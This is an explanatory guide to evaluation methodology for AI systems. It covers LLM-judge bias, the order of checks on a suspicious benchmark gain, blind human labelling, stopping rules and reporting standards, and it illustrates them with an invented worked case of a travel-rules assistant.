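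Low agreement between people doesn't always make their labels useless. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4 analyze cases from the European Court of Human Rights under three different prompts. Three senior law students and three recent judge models rated how thorough the analyses were. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.41 among the models and only 0.09 among the students. Each model's ratings correlated with the students' average at between 0.16 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judge models are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

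The models' correlations are weak partly because the students' ratings are so noisy. The students gave most analyses a 4 or 5 and were within one point of each other 87% of the time, so there was little variation for anyone to agree on. Agreement between single raters was 0.09, so even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with the average of three.

Although the judge models were poor guides to any single analysis, their ratings showed almost the same gain between prompts as the students' ratings did. An expert's step-by-step prompt raised the average rating the students gave by 0.50 points over the plain prompt, and the average the models gave by 0.52. The students and the models also ranked all three prompts in the same order.

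## Which checks to run first and what to report

Few developers have time to run every check on a suspicious gain, and official guidance doesn't settle which should come first. In early 2026 NIST asked for comments on the relative importance of the practices in its draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it an open question what evaluators with few resources should prioritise.

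### Ordering the checks by cost

A sensible order starts with the checks that have the highest chance per hour of explaining the gain. This gives the shortest average time if the checks are independent and the developer stops at the first one that explains the gain. Suppose reading the items takes 2 hours and has a 30% chance of explaining the gain, while blind human labelling takes 12 hours and has a 40% chance. Reading first takes 2 + 0.7 × 12 = 10.4 hours on average, and labelling first takes 12 + 0.6 × 2 = 13.2 hours.

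Developers can only guess at these chances, but the order below stays the same across a wide range of guesses. The times are rough estimates for a 200-item test with saved answers.

| Check | Time | How much of a gain it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Count time-outs, unreadable answers and missing items, and compare versions and settings | Under an hour | All of it |
| Read the discordant items | One to two hours | All of it |
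| Estimate the luck from the number of configurations tried | Minutes | About 5 points for the best of 40 on 200 items |
| Score both sets of saved answers again with one judge, hiding labels and swapping the order of any pairs | About an hour | All of it, if the judge changed or reacted to labels or order |
| Run both frozen configurations on untouched items | Hours to days | The part that came from selection |
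| Collect blind human labels | A day or more | The part that came from the judge |
| Ask another team to rebuild the test | Weeks | The part that came from the harness or grader |

Rerunning the judge under the same conditions is also quick, but on several hundred items it rarely changes a gain by more than about a point.

Harness faults are worth checking for early because they can affect one configuration far more than another. Cursor, a coding tool company, reran the software benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual in a stricter harness that hid each project's later history and blocked most internet access. The standard and stricter scores differed by less than 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6 but by 9.1 points for Opus 4.8 Max. Comparing the two models in the standard harness would therefore have overstated the newer one's lead by more than 8 points.

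Repairs should also come before the final test, because untouched items lose their value once a developer has acted on the results. Terminal-Bench numbers its versions according to how much work a repair requires. Changing the tasks, tools or time limits requires running the agents again. Changing the grader requires only regrading the saved answers, and changing the documentation requires neither.

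### The case for starting with validity

Some researchers would first ask whether the score supports the claim at all. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to, as the idea that organises all the others. As evidence of construct validity, *Measuring what Matters* (2025) says that the tasks should cover the important parts of the ability, and that the scores should predict later performance and correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities but not unrelated ones.

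If validity fails, passing the other checks can't support the claim. Suppose a company wants to say that customers get better help, but its judge mostly rewards politeness. A 12-point gain could remain after every repair and appear again on untouched items without showing that customers get better help, and the hours spent looking for time-outs would have been wasted.

The validity of automated scoring also matters before any gain appears. A developer who tries 40 prompts and keeps the one the judge scores highest is selecting for whatever raises that score, including the judge's mistakes. The Network recommends checking automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample.

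The main argument against checking validity first is the time it takes. Showing that a score predicts what happens to real customers can take months, while counting time-outs takes less than an hour and may be enough to explain the gain. A gain can also be useful without supporting a broad claim about ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accepts that a test may respond to a meaningful change even if it is a poor measure of a general ability, and recommends that authors say how they intend to interpret and use the scores before they treat a difference in scores as a difference in ability.

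The two orders are compatible if the developer splits the validity work into parts. Writing down the exact claim takes ten minutes and should come first. Comparing the judge's verdicts with people's on about 50 answers should come before the search for a better prompt. The work on real outcomes takes months and can wait until a gain has passed the quicker checks.

### A worked case

In an invented example, a team runs an assistant that answers employees' questions about a company's travel rules. The team tries 40 prompts on 200 items, and a judge passes or fails each answer. The default prompt is the baseline. The team skipped the early comparison between the judge's verdicts and people's.

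| Step | Baseline passes | Winner passes | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 development items | 104 | 128 | 12 |
| The same items after repairing time-outs | 112 | 128 | 8 |
| 400 untouched items | 224 | 244 | 5 |
| Five reruns of the judge on those answers | | | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| Blind human labels on the 84 discordant items | 34 alone | 38 alone | 1 |

The team starts with failures unrelated to the content of the answers. Eight of the baseline's failures were time-outs from an afternoon when the server was slow, and the winning configuration had none. The team raises the time limit for both configurations and reruns the eight items, which all pass. It doesn't rerun the baseline's other failures, because giving only one configuration a second try would raise its score by luck.

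The new time limit also has to be reasonable, because a very long one could change what the test measures. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's experiment, reports that allowing up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented spurious failures, but that more generous allowances helped agents solve problems they couldn't solve before.

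Luck in choosing the best of 40 prompts could still explain much of the remaining 8 points, so the team freezes both configurations and runs them once on 400 untouched items. The winner alone passes 52 items and the baseline alone passes 32. With $f$ fixes, $b$ breaks and $n$ items, the standard error of the gain is

$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{f + b - (f-b)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{84 - 1}}{400} \approx 2.3 \text{ points}$$

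The gain is 5 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 9.5.

A winner can lose more than this in practice. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) describes a search whose chosen configuration scored 23.4 with the tasks in one order and 18.5 in the order used for the final report. A rival configuration went from 22.4 to 23.2. The paper attributes the change to seed noise and reports a general recipe instead of a single best configuration.

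Many teams would publish the 5-point gain at this stage, especially after five reruns of the judge gave gains between 4.5 and 5.5 points. This team also has two people blindly label both answers to each of the 84 discordant items, and a third person settles their disagreements. They find 38 items that only the winner passes, 34 that only the baseline passes and 12 ties. The gain falls to 1 point, with an interval from about −3 to 5.

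### Why the stable 5 points were wrong

Comparing the two sets of labels shows where the other 4 points came from.

| Judge's verdict | Readers pass only the winner | Readers pass only the baseline | Readers call a tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winner passes | 37 | 4 | 11 | 52 |
| Only the baseline passes | 1 | 30 | 1 | 32 |
| Total | 38 | 34 | 12 | 84 |

The readers agreed with 30 of the 32 verdicts for the baseline but only 37 of the 52 for the winner. Most of the 15 verdicts they rejected were for confident, neatly summarised answers that left out an exception to a travel rule. The judge missed these omissions every time it scored the answers, so the reruns could reveal only its random errors, which moved the gain by about half a point either way. The consistent error added 4 points to the gain. It also appeared on the untouched items because the winning prompt produced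 the same style of answer there.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an error of similar size with real models. Two models differed by 0.3 points in accuracy on mathematics questions with known answers, but one judge's scores put the less accurate model ahead by 4.6 points.

### Labelling some of the other items

The 1-point estimate assumes that the judge was right about the 316 items on which it gave both answers the same verdict, passing both on 192 and failing both on 124. Nobody has checked those items. If the judge passed both answers to an item when only one was good, that item belongs among the discordant ones.

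Checking only the discordant items tends to make a real gain look smaller. Suppose a judge makes random errors on 10% of answers. If only one of two answers is good, the judge will label them differently with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Relabelling the discordant items would recover only 82% of a real gain, so a gain of 5 points would look like 4.1. If the judge tends to miss one configuration's improvements, the loss can be larger.

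Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new test with an imperfect older one and use a third test only where the first two disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for such comparisons, advises against this because it gives biased estimates. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* has an appendix on the problems with this practice, which regulators call discrepant resolution.

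*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* shows how to handle the extra results. The study compared a new system for detecting respiratory infections with an older test and found 86 disagreements. A third test agreed with the new system in 55 of these cases and with the older test in 31. The researchers reported these numbers but didn't change any result in the new system's favour, because a test used only on the disagreements couldn't establish which result was correct.

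In the invented case, the readers also label 80 of the other 316 items, chosen at random. They find three that only the winner should have passed and three that only the baseline should have passed. The estimate stays at 1 point, but the interval widens to about −5 to 7 because each sampled item represents about four. If the six items had split 5 to 1 in the winner's favour, the estimate would have been 5 points. The labels remove the support for the judge's 5-point gain, but they don't rule out a real gain of that size. A team that needs a firmer answer should label all 316.

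### When to stop

Stopping rules work best if the team writes them before the first check, when it doesn't yet know which rule would favour the result it wants. The Network describes a stricter version, preregistration, in which evaluators approve the planned experiments and a draft report before they start working with the model. Leech and colleagues think preregistration suits evaluations better than model design, because design is more chaotic.

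The most important rule sets the smallest gain worth reporting. If the team chooses 3 points and the whole interval lies below 3, it can stop and conclude that the prompt isn't worth adopting. It can report an improvement if the estimate is at least 3 and the interval excludes zero after every planned check. Any other result is inconclusive, including the one in the invented case. The team can then collect more items, with the number fixed in advance, or stop and say that it doesn't know.

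Each check also needs a stopping point. A reviewer can stop reading after 30 randomly chosen items without a fault, because a common fault would probably have appeared by then. Judge reruns can stop once the spread in their scores is small compared with the uncertainty from the items. In the invented case, two or three reruns would have been enough.

If the gain disappears early, the team can skip the remaining checks after testing the repair that removed it. If the gain survives, the team should finish the list, because stopping after the untouched items would have meant publishing the 5-point gain.

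### When checks disagree

Two checks can disagree by chance. The winner gained 8 points on the 200 development items and 5 on the 400 untouched ones. At these sample sizes, the difference between the gains has a standard error of about 4 points, so it is too imprecise to show how much of the 8-point gain was luck. The team should report the 5-point gain, since the untouched items played no part in choosing the winner.

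The readers and the judge scored the same answers, so an easier set of items can't explain their disagreement. They gave different verdicts on 17 of the 84 discordant items. Someone can look up the travel rules for those 17 in an hour or two and find out who was right. If the claim were about tone, no rulebook would settle it, and the readers' opinion should count for more if they resemble the assistant's users. Averaging the judge's 5 points and the readers' 1 would give 3, a figure neither set of labels supports.

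Teams can also use human labels to correct the judge's pass rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a sample that both people and the judge have labelled to estimate $q_1$, the share of good answers the judge passes, and $q_0$, the share of bad answers it fails. If the judge's pass rate is $p$, the corrected rate is

$$\frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

This correction can make a comparison worse. Suppose the team takes its error rates from an older sample, in which the judge passed 90% of good answers and failed 80% of bad ones, and applies them to both prompts. The winner's 61% becomes 58.6% and the baseline's 56% becomes 51.4%, so the gain rises from 5 points to 7.1, although the readers found a gain of only 1 point. The error arises because the formula assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both prompts' answers, when in this case the rates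 differ.

Fiedler warns against sharing error rates in this way. The denominator in the formula measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad, with 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. In simulations with a weak judge and a large gap like this, the correction with shared error rates was more biased than the judge's raw scores. A team should therefore label answers from both configurations and estimate the error rates separately.

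### A version for one day

Two people with saved answers and 150 untouched items can do a useful check in a day. They first write down the claim, the smallest gain worth reporting and the number of configurations tried. Over the next hour, they count time-outs and unreadable answers and confirm that both runs used the same judge, test version and settings. They then run both configurations on five spare items to check that the setup works, and start the final run.

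During the run, they read the discordant items from the development set. If they find a faulty grader, they can regrade the new answers in the afternoon, but if they find a fault that affects how the system writes its answers, they have to stop the run and start again.

The evaluators then test the judge. If it compares pairs, they show it two identical answers, then a real pair in both orders. This takes three calls per item, or 150 calls for 50 items. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* used six calls per task because it ran the check under two sets of instructions. If the judge scores answers one at a time, the evaluators can have it score the same 50 items twice, once with all labels removed.

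They spend the next two hours blind-labeling answers from the final run. Thirty discordant items and fifteen others is a reasonable sample. They write the report in the last hour.

With 150 untouched items and disagreement on 21% of them, the standard error is 3.7 points, so the test has an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the gain is about 10 points or more. That is enough to cast doubt on many false 12-point gains, but not to confirm a 3-point gain. If the estimate at the end of the day is 5 points, with an interval from −2 to 12, the team should call the gain unconfirmed. If there isn't time for all the checks in a day, the team should drop the judge reruns first and keep the counting, the reading and the test on untouched items.

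### A model reporting paragraph

The team in the invented case could report its result as follows.

> We compared a revised prompt with our default prompt. To choose the revised prompt, we tried 40 prompts on 200 development items, using earlier scores to guide some of the later prompts, and took the one with the highest pass rate. It passed 128 items. The default passed 104, or 112 after we repaired eight time-outs. We ran both prompts with the same model version, tools, temperature and time limit. We then froze them and ran each once on 400 untouched items. One judge scored all the answers, with a prompt that we wrote before the search and didn't change. The judge passed 244 answers from the revised prompt and 224 from the default, a gain of 5 points (95% interval 0.5 to 9.5). Five reruns of the judge gave gains of 4.5 to 5.5 points. Blind human labels on the 84 items where the judge's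 verdicts on the two prompts differed, and on 80 of the other 316, gave a gain of 1 point (−5 to 7). The judge's result failed this check, so we don't claim that the revised prompt gives better answers. We publish the judge's exact version and full prompt, along with every answer, verdict and label.

Most published results come with far less information. *EvalCards* (2025) argued that reporting standards hadn't kept up with the growth of evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both published results, the developers reported none of these settings and the outside evaluators reported 16.6% of them.

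The Network recommends recording every setting tried, which ones the evaluators discarded and why they chose the final one. It also recommends saving the judge's logs, the provider's name and the exact version of the code. The model paragraph gives only the number of prompts and how the team chose the winner, so the rest belongs in files published with it.

As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. With the invented team's 600 items, that would leave 120 to 180 for the final test and raise the standard error from 2.3 points to between 3.4 and 4.2, too much to distinguish a 5-point gain from zero. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of items matters more. A team that expects a small gain should first calculate how many items the final test needs and tune on the rest.

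*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides 45 questions about the judge, including which judge models and prompts the developers tried, what the tuning showed, when they stopped, and whether they changed the criteria afterwards. The paragraph's sentence about writing the judge prompt before the search answers several of these. The paragraph doesn't cover the questions about the people the evaluation affects or the harm a wrong result could do, which would matter more for a medical assistant than for one that explains travel rules.

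Software can record many of the technical details. *JudgeArena* (2026) describes a program that saves the exact command, the code version and a digital fingerprint of the judge's prompt. If someone turns on explanations between two runs, the fingerprint changes, so anyone comparing the records can see that the prompts differed.

Leech and colleagues consider the idea that complete reporting would in theory remove most problems with evaluations, but point out that supplementary material can run to hundreds of pages, more than readers can sensibly analyse. A short paragraph gives readers the facts most likely to change their minds about the gain, and the files let a determined reader check them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results on every item. From the two pass rates alone, 61% and 56%, an outsider couldn't have found the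 84 items the claim depended on.
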